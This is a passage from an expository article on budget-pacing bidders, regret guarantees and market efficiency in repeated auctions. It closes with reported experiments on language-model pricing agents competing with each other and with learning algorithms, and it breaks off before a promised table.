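Agents usually stay within a budget by *pacing*, which means bidding their value times a multiplier and adjusting the multiplier as they spend. In a second-price auction, a multiplier of 0.5 wins every item that costs at most half its value, so each dollar buys at least two dollars of value. If the competing bids don't react to the agent, no other way of spending the same money collects more value, so the agent only has to find the right multiplier.

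Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, study a one-line rule for finding it, similar to the feedback controllers that large ad platforms use:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ρ − p_t).

Here λ_t is the multiplier in round t, ρ is the budget per auction, p_t is what the agent paid in round t (zero if it lost) and η is the learning rate. The agent in the table has a budget of 2 per auction, η = 0.05 and a starting multiplier of 0.5.

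| Round | Value | Multiplier | Bid | Bid to beat | Pays | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 3.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

The agent spends 13, which is 1 more than its budget of 12. Under this rule, the overspending always equals the drop in the multiplier divided by η, which here is 0.05/0.05 = 1. An agent that starts with a low enough multiplier can't overspend. With values up to 10, a multiplier of 0.2 produces bids of at most 2, so at that multiplier the agent never pays more than its per-auction budget, and the multiplier never falls below 0.2.

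For a return target, the agent raises the multiplier when it is beating the target and lowers it when it is falling short, so the multiplier can rise above 1. Suppose every item is worth 10, the bid to beat is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and the agent only has to break even. A bid of 20 wins every item at an average price of 10, which meets the target exactly, so the agent bids twice what the items are worth. The buyers in the third section protected themselves against much of what a seller could take by never bidding above an item's value, but that rule would keep this agent from winning as many items as its target allows.

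In first-price auctions, one multiplier isn't always enough. The paper on first-price autobidding gives an example in which the item is always worth 0.5, the competing bid is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent must break even. Bidding 0 every time wins an average value of 0.25 a round and more than meets the target. Bidding 1 every time misses the target. Bidding 1 in a random third of the rounds and 0 in the others wins 0.33 a round and breaks even. The paper's algorithms have regret of order √T against the best strategy of this kind if the agent sees the competing bids, and T^(3/4) if it learns only whether it won. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 or about 32,000 over a million rounds.

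These bounds assume that the competing bids come from the same distribution throughout. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (Wang and Jiang, 2025) allows the bidder's own values to drift but still assumes that the competition stays the same on average. Regret is then of order √T plus a term for the total drift. If the bidder has a forecast of how much to spend in each period, the forecast's error replaces the drift term, which should help an advertiser with predictable seasons.

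### Spend now or save for later?

When the competing bids can follow any pattern, vanishing regret becomes impossible. The following example adapts one from *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018). An agent with a budget of 5,000 enters 10,000 second-price auctions and wants to win as many as possible. It wins ties. The rival bids 1 in each of the first 5,000 auctions. After that, the rival either bids 0.5 every time or always bids more than the agent can afford.

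If the rival's bid drops to 0.5, the best plan in hindsight is to spend 2,500 in each half, which wins 7,500 auctions. If the bidder cannot win the later items, the best plan is to spend the whole budget in the first half, which wins 5,000.

| Spent in the first half | Wins if the rival drops to 0.5 | Regret | Wins if later items are out of reach | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 0 |
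| 4,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,750 | 6,250 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 1,250 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

At half-time the agent has seen the same bids in both cases, so it can't tell which row it should be in. Whatever it does, its regret in one of the two cases is at least 1,250, an eighth of the number of rounds. Doubling the number of rounds and the budget doubles every number in the table, so the regret per round never shrinks. This can happen even if the rival isn't hostile, since it might run low on money or have a big sale coming up.

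With a budget, researchers also change the benchmark, comparing the agent with the best fixed *mix* of bids instead of the best single bid. The 7,500 wins come from bidding 1 in a random half of the rounds and 0.5 in the rest, whereas no single bid wins more than 5,000.

The agent can still secure a fraction of the hindsight optimum. Spending 4,000 in the first half secures 80 percent of it in both cases, and no plan guarantees more. Immorlica and colleagues show that with many phases and a budget that may be small, the best guaranteed fraction is of order 1/log T. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) shows that the agent can secure a constant fraction if the budget grows in proportion to the number of auctions, as it does with a fixed budget per auction. That fraction depends on how tight the budget is. For second-price auctions, *Learning in Repeated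 Auctions with Budgets* (Balseiro and Gur, 2019) had already shown that pacing has vanishing regret when the competing bids come from a fixed distribution, and does as well as any strategy can in the worst case when they are arbitrary.

A constant-fraction guarantee is much weaker than vanishing regret, because an agent can meet it while forever winning a fifth less than it could have.

### When every bidder paces

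Real competing bids come mostly from other pacing agents, not from random draws or an adversary. In *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) prove that a market made up only of such agents is not, in general, easier to learn in than the worst case.

In this setting, n bidders compete in T second-price auctions. The items are independent draws from one distribution, so nothing in the environment changes except the bids. Each bidder either has a budget and maximizes its profit or has a return target and maximizes its value. The question is whether some method of setting the multipliers makes every bidder's per-round regret vanish while all of them meet their constraints.

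The answer depends on *PPAD*, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast way to find one, the best-known example being computing a Nash equilibrium. Unless fast randomized algorithms exist for the hardest problems in this class, every efficient method fails in some markets, leaving at least one bidder with regret or overspending essentially proportional to T. This holds even if the platform sets all bidders' multipliers together. Adding bidders doesn't help much, because the guaranteed shortfall per round falls more slowly than any fixed inverse power of n, the number of bidders.

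Without budgets, all agents can have vanishing regret at once, because multiplicative weights guarantees it to each agent whatever the others do. This argument fails with budgets because no such individual guarantee exists.

The proof depends on how much profit a bidder loses when its multiplier fluctuates. For example, suppose every item is worth 10 to a bidder, the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the budget is 2 per auction. A steady multiplier of 0.63 uses up the budget and earns a profit of 4.32 per auction. A multiplier that spends half the time at 0.4 and half at 0.8 also uses up the budget but earns only 4, because it buys items at 7 in some rounds and turns down items at 5 in others. The bidder loses 0.32 per auction for as long as the multiplier fluctuates this way.

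Yang and colleagues make this general. They translate each multiplier α into μ = 1/α − 1, the extra cost that the bidder in effect puts on each dollar. At a multiplier of 0.5, μ is 1, and the bidder treats every dollar as if it cost two. They then show that

regret ≥ (σ/2) × [sum over rounds of (μ_t − average μ)²] + μ* × (unspent budget) − a constant,

where μ* is the best fixed μ in hindsight and σ is positive if the bidder's profit changes smoothly with its spending. In the example σ is 0.64 and the formula guarantees a loss of at least 0.125 per auction, a bit over a third of the actual loss.

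The impossibility follows in three steps.

1. If every bidder has low regret and stays within its budget, every bidder's μ must barely move.
2. The nearly constant multipliers then form an approximate *pacing equilibrium*, a set of fixed multipliers at which all the bidders meet their budgets and nobody holds back without needing to.
3. Earlier work had shown that finding a pacing equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even approximately. An efficient method with low regret for everyone would find one, so no such method exists if PPAD-hard problems are really hard.

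The theorem applies when the number of auctions is polynomial in the number of bidders. With exponentially many auctions, the bidders could find an equilibrium by brute force and then keep playing it, but this would not help a real advertiser.

Yang and colleagues also simulated a market with three bidders, using an example from earlier work on autobidding, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how ordinary software behaves in an ordinary-looking market. Three kinds of item are equally common, and each kind has two bidders who want it.

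| Item | Worth about 2/3 to | Worth about 1/3 to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bidder 1 | Bidder 3 |
| B | Bidder 2 | Bidder 1 |
| C | Bidder 3 | Bidder 2 |

The bidder in the middle column usually wins, at a price set by the bidder in the last column. If bidder 1 raises its bids, bidder 2 pays more for B and has to lower its own bids. Bidder 3 then pays less for C, has money left over and bids more. This makes A more expensive for bidder 1, which lowers its bids, and each of these changes then reverses.

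In the simulations, the multipliers repeated this loop indefinitely. This happened with the controller from the first table, run in continuous time, and with two versions of online mirror descent, the standard theoretical method for learning multipliers. A learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the usual choice for low regret, didn't stop it. Every bidder's regret grew in proportion to T, under both budgets and return targets.

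Pacing works better in some markets. Balseiro and Gur give conditions under which the multipliers converge when all bidders pace, and find that in large markets a single bidder gains almost nothing by switching to another strategy. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the harm to the market as a whole even when the multipliers don't converge, which bears on the question of efficiency in the next section. But a platform generally can't promise an individual advertiser that the platform's agent will have no regret.

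### What one budgeted bidder can still secure

A bidder can aim for its fair share, a more modest goal than the hindsight optimum. In *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions*, Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) study bidders who value every win equally and apply the pacing rule directly to the bid, so that b_{t+1} = b_t + η(ρ − p_t). Such a bidder with a fifth of all the money in the market wins about a fifth of the auctions, even if all the others collude against it.

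To see why, scale money so that the budgets total 1 per auction, with 0.2 for the bidder and 0.8 for the others. Suppose the others try to hold the bidder's bid steady at some level b.

- The bid stays put only if the bidder pays 0.2 per auction on average. It never pays more than b for a win, so it wins at least a share 0.2/b of the auctions.
- The others must pay at least b for each of their wins, so they can afford at most a share 0.8/b.

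The first limit leaves the others less than 80 percent of the auctions if b is below 1, and the second does the same if b is above 1. At b = 1 they get exactly 80 percent. They can win more by moving the bid up and down, but the proof limits this gain to 3√T wins when η is 1/√T. The bidder therefore wins at least 1,700 of 10,000 auctions, or 197,000 of a million.

The guarantee holds in both first-price and second-price auctions, as long as the other bidders keep to their budgets. If everyone uses the rule in first-price auctions, the bids settle close to 1 and each bidder's wins are spread evenly over time. Bidders with equal budgets end up taking turns. The cycling does not appear here, though these bidders all want the same items equally.

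When values differ, a fair share of the wins is no longer the right measure, so Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos ask how much a rival can gain by anticipating the pacing rule. The Stackelberg value needs adjusting first, because a rival with a budget may earn more by changing strategy midway. In their example, two players each choose between two actions. If both choose the first, each gets 3 and the rival pays 3. If both choose the second, each gets 1 and the rival pays nothing. Otherwise nobody gets anything. With a budget of 0.5 per round, the rival's best single strategy is to always choose the second action, which earns 1 per round. If it chooses the first action for a sixth of the game and the second after that, it averages 4/3, even against a player who responds perfectly at every moment. The extra third comes from the budget, not from anybody's learning. The appropriate benchmark, the *Budgeted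 Stackelberg value*, therefore allows two phases.

Against a learner that uses the pacing rule, no rival can beat this benchmark by more than order T^(2/3) over T auctions, as long as the learner's positive values are never tiny compared with the rival's. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million auctions. The result holds for second-price auctions, and for first-price auctions if the learner sticks to pacing.

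The benchmark itself can still be unfavorable to the learner. Suppose both bidders have a budget of 1 per auction and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both pace, each collects 0.33 in value per auction with a multiplier of 6. A rival can collect 0.36 by committing to a strategy that bids high even on items it hardly wants. This makes the learner pay more for its wins and lowers its multiplier to 4.8, so the rival pays about a fifth less for any given item.

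The pacing rule resists manipulation partly because it can't accumulate much from past rounds. A mean-based learner compares bids by their total past payoff, so a bad bid can build up a lead of several thousand, and the lead grows with the length of the game. A pacing learner tracks only one number, and the proof shows that a rival can gain at most on the order of 1/η by pushing that number to a favorable level.

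Limited memory doesn't protect a learner in every game. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026), an optimizer facing online gradient ascent in a three-action game without budgets averages 1/2 a round, above its Stackelberg value of 1/3, by changing its play each time the learner has nearly adapted. No deterministic rule is safe in every game either, because in matching pennies the optimizer can compute the learner's next move. The paper gives a randomized algorithm that protects the learner in all games with budgets. The table compares what a learner can achieve with and without a budget.

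| Guarantee | Without a budget | With a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Low regret against every sequence of moves | Yes | No |
| Low swap regret | Yes | No |
| Low regret against an opponent who keeps to one mixed strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Optimizer limited to its (Budgeted) Stackelberg value | Yes | Yes |

The algorithm forecasts what each action will earn and cost, then plays the best response that the budget allows. Its forecasts must be right on average over the rounds in which it gave the same response, which stops an optimizer from profiting from its mistakes. This doesn't guarantee low regret. A learner can be impossible to manipulate and still play too cautiously forever, because it never discovers an action that it could afford part of the time. The algorithm therefore needs a separate correction for errors in the forecast costs. Without budgets, low swap regret was enough to prevent both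 manipulation and high regret.

### Stating a false budget or target

An advertiser can also manipulate its own agent by misstating a limit, instead of a value as in the fifth section. The fair-share result makes the effect of a false budget easy to calculate. Suppose two advertisers enter 10,000 first-price auctions, a win is worth 1 to each, and each can spend up to 5,000. Their agents use the rule above, so they spend nearly all of their budgets and split the wins in proportion to them.

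| Budgets stated | Price per win | Wins | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 (true) | 1.00 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 0 and 0 |
| 2,000 and 5,000 | 0.70 | 2,857 and 7,143 | 857 and 2,143 |
| 2,500 and 2,500 | 0.50 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 2,500 and 2,500 |

The agents maximize only wins, so advertisers who value leftover money have to account for it in the budgets they report. In the last row, neither advertiser can gain by changing its reported budget alone, and the seller collects half of what it would have from true budgets. This applies only to advertisers who keep what they don't spend. A marketing department that loses its unspent budget at year's end has no reason to understate it. Yang and colleagues cite work on how much efficiency a market can lose when advertisers choose their budgets strategically.

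Advertisers can adjust their return targets in the same way. The agent that had to break even on items worth 10 won all of them and made no profit. If its advertiser would accept breaking even but prefers profit, it should set a return target of 2. The agent then bids 10, wins half the items at an average price of 5, and makes an average profit of 2.5 per auction.

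## Do low-regret agents make a market efficient?

A regret guarantee concerns one agent's earnings, but a platform or regulator also wants to know whether items go to the bidders who value them most. If every agent in a market has low regret, no agent would have gained much by always making one fixed bid against the bids the others made. The frequencies of the bid combinations that occurred are therefore close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hartline explains that these frequencies approach the set of such equilibria but don't have to converge to a single one.

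Any welfare bound that holds for all coarse correlated equilibria therefore also holds for a market of no-regret agents. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio of the worst equilibrium welfare to the best possible welfare. If it is 1/2, the market achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. Some papers invert the ratio and call this a price of anarchy of 2.

### Why a first-price auction secures half the welfare

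*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) proves the simplest efficiency bound by considering what a bidder would have earned by bidding half its value. Suppose the same bidders enter T first-price auctions with no reserve price, and the highest value among them is v.

1. Take a round in which the winning bid is p. If p is below v/2, the highest-value bidder could have won by bidding v/2, and would have earned v/2. If p is higher, a bid of v/2 would have earned nothing, or v/2 in a lucky tie. Either way, it would have earned at least v/2 − p.
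2. The highest-value bidder therefore earned at least the sum of v/2 − p over all rounds, minus its regret.
3. Each of the other bidders earned at least zero, minus its regret, because it could have bid 0 throughout.
4. The seller earned the sum of the p's.

Welfare is what the bidders and the seller earn in total. Adding steps 2 to 4 cancels the p's and shows that welfare is at least Tv/2 minus the bidders' total regret. The same proof works if values change from round to round, as long as each bidder has low regret relative to the rule "bid half my current value".

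The proof allows the other bidders to plan around the learner as much as they like, provided they don't lose money overall. In the earlier example where a rival taught a learner to bid low, the rival won 5,000 of 28,000 items that were worth 1 to the rival and 2 or 4 to the learner. Welfare was still 90 percent of the maximum.

Comparing against a random bid instead of v/2 gives a better bound. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) proves that first-price auctions achieve at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible welfare, or about 63 percent. Suppose the highest-value bidder draws its bid b from between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − b). A winning bid of b earns v − b, which cancels the density, so the average profit equals the length of the part of the range above p. That length is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p. A bidder with low regret toward every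 fixed bid also has low regret toward any mixture of them, so the rest of the proof works with 1 − 1/e in place of 1/2. The bound also holds when a platform sells many items at once in separate first-price auctions, as long as no bidder needs one item to make use of another.

These percentages are less impressive when there are few bidders. With two, choosing the winner by coin flip would also achieve at least half the maximum welfare on average. With a hundred, choosing at random might achieve only one percent, while the auction would still guarantee 63 percent.

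In second-price auctions, low regret does not generally guarantee efficiency. Suppose one bidder values an item at 10 and always bids 0, while another values it at 1 and always bids 20. Neither has any regret, but welfare is a tenth of the maximum. This problem doesn't arise if values are fixed and no bidder bids above its value. The highest-value bidder could then have won every round at a profit by bidding its value, so it would have high regret if it lost often.

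### The exact worst case for one item

*Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) finds how inefficient a first-price auction for a single item can get when the bidders' values are fixed. In its opening example, the item is worth 1 to one bidder and 2 to the other, and the two bids are almost equal in every round.

| Share of rounds | Winning bid | Winner's value |
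|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 11% | 0.8 | 2 |
| 19% | 0.9 | 2 |
| 63% | 1 | 2 |

The lower-value bidder earns 0.038 a round, and no fixed bid would have earned it more than 0.037. The higher-value bidder earns 1.016, while its best fixed bid would have earned 1. Neither has any regret, yet the lower-value bidder wins the item in 4 percent of rounds, and the seller averages 0.906 a round instead of the 1 it would get from truthful bids in a second-price auction.

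In the worst case, welfare falls to 63 percent of the maximum, so the general bound is exact even for one item. In the example that reaches this bound, however, one bidder bids more than the item is worth to it. If nobody overbids, welfare is at least 81.4 percent of the maximum. It falls to that level when the lower value is about 73 percent of the higher one and the higher-value bidder wins only about a third of the rounds.

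Revenue can fall much further, to 1 − 2/e of the second-highest value, or about 26 percent, even if nobody overbids. In one such example, two bidders both value the item at 1, always bid the same random amount as each other, and each win half the time. This mirrors the two-seller example, with an average bid of 0.26 in place of an average price of 0.74. The outcome is efficient because the item always goes to somebody who values it at 1. With more bidders of equal value, the lowest possible revenue rises quickly, to 59 percent of that value with three bidders, 80 percent with four and 91 percent with five.

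Common algorithms do better than these worst cases. Kolumbus and Nisan showed that two mean-based agents with fixed values end up close to the second-price outcome if their bid frequencies settle. Feldman and colleagues prove that low swap regret rules out the worst cases, because the highest-value bidder then always wins and pays at least the second-highest value. If winning bids sometimes fell below that value, one of the top two bidders would win at most half of the rounds with the lowest winning bids. It could have won all of them by raising its bid slightly in just those rounds, and the missed gain counts toward its swap regret.

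A first-price auction can be inefficient even when no bidder is learning. Suppose one bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the other's anything from 0 to 2, and each knows only its own. In the equilibrium between fully rational bidders, which William Vickrey studied in 1961, the weaker bidder bids more aggressively. With a value of 0.8 it bids about 0.46, and beats a stronger bidder with a value of 0.9, who bids about 0.40. *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) shows that equilibria of this kind can lose up to about 14 percent of the best possible welfare when the bidders' values are independent.

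### Liquid welfare when bidders have budgets

When bidders have budgets, low regret alone no longer guarantees any level of efficiency in a second-price auction. The usual measure of efficiency is then *liquid welfare*, which counts the value of what each bidder wins only up to its budget. It equals the most that a seller who knew every bidder's values and budget could charge for the same allocation.

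Gaitonde and colleagues give an example with two advertisers, A and B, who value an item at 2 and 1. A can spend 0.01 per auction on average, and B can spend 1. If A always bids 2 and B always bids 0, A wins everything for free. Neither has any regret, since B would have to pay 2 for something worth 1. Liquid welfare is 0.01 per auction, though it would be 1 if B got the items, and shrinking A's budget makes the ratio of the two arbitrarily small. It is debatable whether this is a failure, because the items go to the advertiser who values them most. Ordinary welfare is therefore at its maximum, and liquid welfare is low only because it leaves out value that A couldn't pay for.

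If both advertisers use gradient-based pacing, like the rule in the previous section, this can't last. A and B start by bidding their full values of 2 and 1, so A pays 1 for its first win, a hundred times its budget per auction. Its bids then fall until it wins about one auction in a hundred, and B wins the rest. Liquid welfare is then close to 1. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that when every bidder paces this way, liquid welfare is at least half of the optimum, apart from a term of order √T (ignoring logarithms), even if the bids never settle down.

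1. Under the pacing rule, a bidder can spend less than its budget for long only by bidding its full value in many rounds. So each bidder either uses up nearly its whole budget, which is the most it can contribute to liquid welfare, or often bids its full value.
2. If a bidder bids its full value and loses an item that the best allocation would have given it, the winner pays at least that value.
3. Payments therefore cover the shortfall from the optimum, apart from the small term. Nobody pays more than its budget or the value of what it wins, so total payments are at most the liquid welfare. The shortfall is then no larger than the liquid welfare itself, which must be at least half of the optimum.

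The theorem covers first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions. Bidders' values can be correlated within a round but must be independent from one round to the next.

*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to agents that also have a return target. Each agent calculates one bid for the budget and one for the target, places the smaller, and then updates both. The agent never breaks either limit, and if all agents use this method, liquid welfare is again at least half of the optimum. Half is the best possible bound for pacing equilibria in general. The bound is consistent with the result by Yang and colleagues that no efficient method can guarantee low regret to every pacing bidder at once, because a bound on total welfare doesn't require each advertiser to do well. Both theorems assume that all bidders run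 the specified type of algorithm, which is reasonable only where the platform supplies the agents.

Lower regret doesn't always lead to higher liquid welfare. When Gaitonde and colleagues simulated markets with data from Microsoft's Bing, agents that updated their multipliers with Adam, a popular machine-learning optimizer, had lower regret than agents that used gradient pacing but produced less liquid welfare.

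In first-price auctions, weaker assumptions about the algorithms are enough. In the example with A and B, A would have to pay its own bid, so it could afford only tiny bids if it won every item, and B would regret not outbidding it. *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2022) proves that if every bidder does as well as its best fixed multiplier, liquid welfare is at least about 41 percent of the optimum. Values can follow any pattern, and each bidder can use a different algorithm. That condition is hard to meet. If each bidder gets only a fraction 1/γ of what its best multiplier would earn, the optimum can be roughly γ + 1/2 times liquid welfare. The paper's algorithm guarantees γ = T/B for a bidder with budget B over T auctions when values are at most 1. With a budget of 0.2 per auction, γ is 5 and the guaranteed share is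 only about 18 percent.

More recent work gives exact worst cases for coarse correlated equilibria. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, show that first-price auctions achieve about 46 percent of the best possible liquid welfare in the worst case when some agents maximize profit and others maximize value under a return target. If all agents maximize value, the share is 50 percent. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, find the exact worst cases for the main ad auction formats when bidders maximize profit and several items or ad positions are sold at once.

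| Format | Guaranteed share without budgets | Guaranteed share with budgets |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 63% | 46% |
| Second-price, no overbidding | 50% | 50% |
| Generalized second-price, no overbidding | 43% | 39% |

The condition on overbidding has to exclude bids that a bidder couldn't afford, since otherwise the example with A and B would contradict the second row. The first-price figure of 46 percent also holds when each bidder has to use one multiplier for all its items. But Kroll and colleagues cite work showing that under the same restriction, bidders who maximize value within a budget can end up with an arbitrarily small share. So a platform can't infer its market's efficiency from the auction format alone, because efficiency also depends on the goal the platform gives the agents.

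### Efficient markets can still be unfair

Welfare is the total gain to buyer and seller, however they split it, so an efficient market can leave one side with nothing. A seller who takes almost the whole value of every item from a mean-based buyer runs an almost perfectly efficient market, because the buyer gets the item in nearly every round. The table compares the ways of selling to the earlier buyer whose value is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, using averages per round.

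| Seller's method | Welfare | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Posted price of 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Posted price of 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reserve that falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.458 | 0.292 | 0.167 |
| Free at first, then expensive (two bids) | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| Free at first, then expensive (many bids) | almost 0.50 | almost 0.50 | almost 0 |

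The falling reserve exploits the buyer's learning, yet the buyer and seller both do better than at a posted price of 0.5. Compared with a posted price of 0.25, the buyer is worse off and some items go unsold. A regulator who looked only at welfare would rank full extraction above a posted price of 0.5 and equal to a posted price of 0.25.

In retail, the effect of high prices on welfare depends on whether shoppers buy less. In the example with fixed demand, raising the average price from almost zero to 0.74 moves 0.74 a round from shoppers to sellers, and shoppers still buy the same amount. Such prices could still waste resources if the sellers' costs differed and the seller with higher costs made some of the sales.

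With elastic demand, high prices also destroy value. The table uses the earlier example with no costs and a Nash price of 0.4. Shoppers' gain is what they were willing to pay minus what they paid.

| Price at both sellers | Units sold | Sellers earn | Shoppers gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.288 | 0.432 | 0.720 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.384 | 0.192 | 0.576 |

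When the price doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, shoppers lose 0.24 and sellers gain 0.096. The remaining 0.144, a fifth of the welfare at the Nash price, is lost.

### What if the seller changes the rules?

All the auction bounds above assume that the seller keeps the format fixed. All but one, a result on reserve prices by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, also assume that the seller doesn't hold items back. A reserve can break step 4 of the proof for the first-price auction. Step 1 still holds if p stands for the bid to beat, but when nobody meets the reserve, nobody pays p. The seller's revenue is then less than the sum of the p's, so the two no longer cancel. The theorem by Gaitonde and colleagues covers only *core auctions*, in which no group could do better by making its own deal with the seller. A reserve that blocks a sale breaks this condition, because the seller and the highest bidder would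 both gain from trading anyway.

The welfare loss can be large even if the reserve never changes and the bidder is fully rational. For the earlier buyer with values from 1 to a million, every posted price in that range earns the seller 1 a round on average. If the seller picks a price of a million, it sells on average once in a million rounds, and average welfare per round is 1 instead of about 14.8. The seller loses no revenue by this choice, and the buyer has no regret.

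Well-chosen reserves have the opposite effect. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues study first-price auctions in which the seller can predict roughly what each item is worth, and sets a reserve between a fraction η of the most it could collect for the item and that full amount. The guaranteed share of liquid welfare is then 1 − (1 − η)/e if all agents maximize profit, and 1/(2 − η) if all maximize value. With η = 0.5 these shares are 82 and 67 percent, up from 63 and 50 percent without reserves. The result requires every item to sell, which doesn't happen in all coarse correlated equilibria. This condition does hold in the equilibria that regret-minimizing agents reach when a single item is auctioned repeatedly with a fixed reserve.

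## What do experiments and real markets show?

Most of the guarantees so far hold only after many rounds, and a real seller may not have that long. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen before then by having language models set prices against standard learning algorithms.

### Losing money while learning

In their experiment, two sellers offer the same product at a unit cost of 0.10. Each period, buyers take 1,000 units from the cheaper seller, or split their purchases evenly if the prices are equal. Buyers pay at most 0.36 per unit, and the sellers choose among 21 evenly spaced prices from 0.10 to 0.36. A monopolist would earn 260 a period. Competition should push the price down to 0.126 or less, because at those prices neither seller gains by undercutting the other.

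In the main setup, one seller asks Google's Gemini 3 Flash model for new prices every 25 periods. The model gets a summary of recent sales at each price and its own earlier notes, and returns a probability for each of the 21 prices. The seller draws its prices from these probabilities until the next update. The model never sees the rival's prices.

The language model's rival was one of four learners: EXP3, UCB, a bandit version of Blum and Mansour's low-swap-regret method, or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Bichler and colleagues ran each pairing ten times, for 2,000 periods per run. Against each learner, the language model earned an average of 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit by undercutting. In the last 200 periods, it charged less than the learner 57 to 60 percent of the time and more 28 to 38 percent of the time.

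A regret guarantee rules out very little over such a short run. With 21 prices, the bound for EXP3 from the first section allows an average regret of up to 47 percent of the monopoly profit over 2,000 periods, and it falls to one percent only after about 4.4 million periods. Bichler and colleagues also paired seven standard learners with one another for 10 million periods and recorded when prices reached the competitive level and stayed there.

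| Learners in the market | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|
| Both have full feedback | Under 10,000 |
| One has full feedback | 50,000 (median) |
| Neither has full feedback | 600,000 (median), up to several million |

If a store changes its price every hour, 2,000 periods last about 12 weeks and 600,000 periods last 68 years. Ad auctions go faster, but an advertiser that enters 5,000 a day still needs four months to reach 600,000, which may be longer than the campaign.

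The language model had one advantage that is easy to copy. If a price of 0.20 sells in this market, every lower price would have sold too, and if it fails, every higher price would have failed. EXP3 doesn't use this relationship because it treats the 21 prices as unrelated options. Bichler and colleagues imitated the language model with a short formula that favors recently profitable prices, avoids prices above its current range and mostly repeats its recent pricing. When the formula replaced the model, its final prices were within 0.02 of the model's on average. The formula has no regret guarantee, and against some sequences of rival prices its regret grows in proportion to the number of periods.

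With the settings chosen for runs of this length, EXP3 posted a random price 30 percent of the time, which made it easy to undercut. Bichler and colleagues don't claim that the language model would stay ahead in the long run. The model also wasn't exploiting the learners in the strict sense. Buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the 260 available each period, so the model earned only about 12 to 20 percent. A seller that draws its prices from the best fixed distribution can expect about 35 percent once a low-regret rival has had time to respond.

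Learners with full feedback did much better. In another setup, the language model was given both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and set one price every period. It earned 63 percent of the profit in a single run against EXP3. It lost to *coin betting*, an algorithm that learns from what every price would have earned. Coin betting stayed one or two price steps below the model's high prices and earned 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the model stopped setting high prices, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19.

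In these experiments, the learner's losses depended more on the feedback it received than on the type of regret guarantee it had. The low-swap-regret learner did no better than EXP3 against the language model, although low swap regret is the guarantee that keeps an optimizer from exploiting a learner in the long run.

### When language models face each other

If language models earn more than older algorithms, more sellers will use them, and the models will compete with each other. Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on what each model could see. When both sellers' models saw full price histories, prices stayed high and buyers kept only 15 percent of the available gain, compared with 95 percent when both saw summaries.

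To find out why, the researchers started from the full-history setup in a market with logit demand and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made almost no difference. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw history with a summary each roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. These figures are rough because results varied a lot between runs.

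Mixed markets produced a pattern called *anchor-and-harvest*. In one run, a full-history model charged the maximum of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival, which saw summaries and the other seller's prices, matched it two thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time. The sellers together earned 98 percent of the monopoly profit, and the rival got 66 percent of it.

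Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. Reasoning was turned off or set to the minimum. The sellers couldn't communicate and didn't know the demand curve. Each model saw the last 20 rounds and two short notes to itself. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds of seven combinations.

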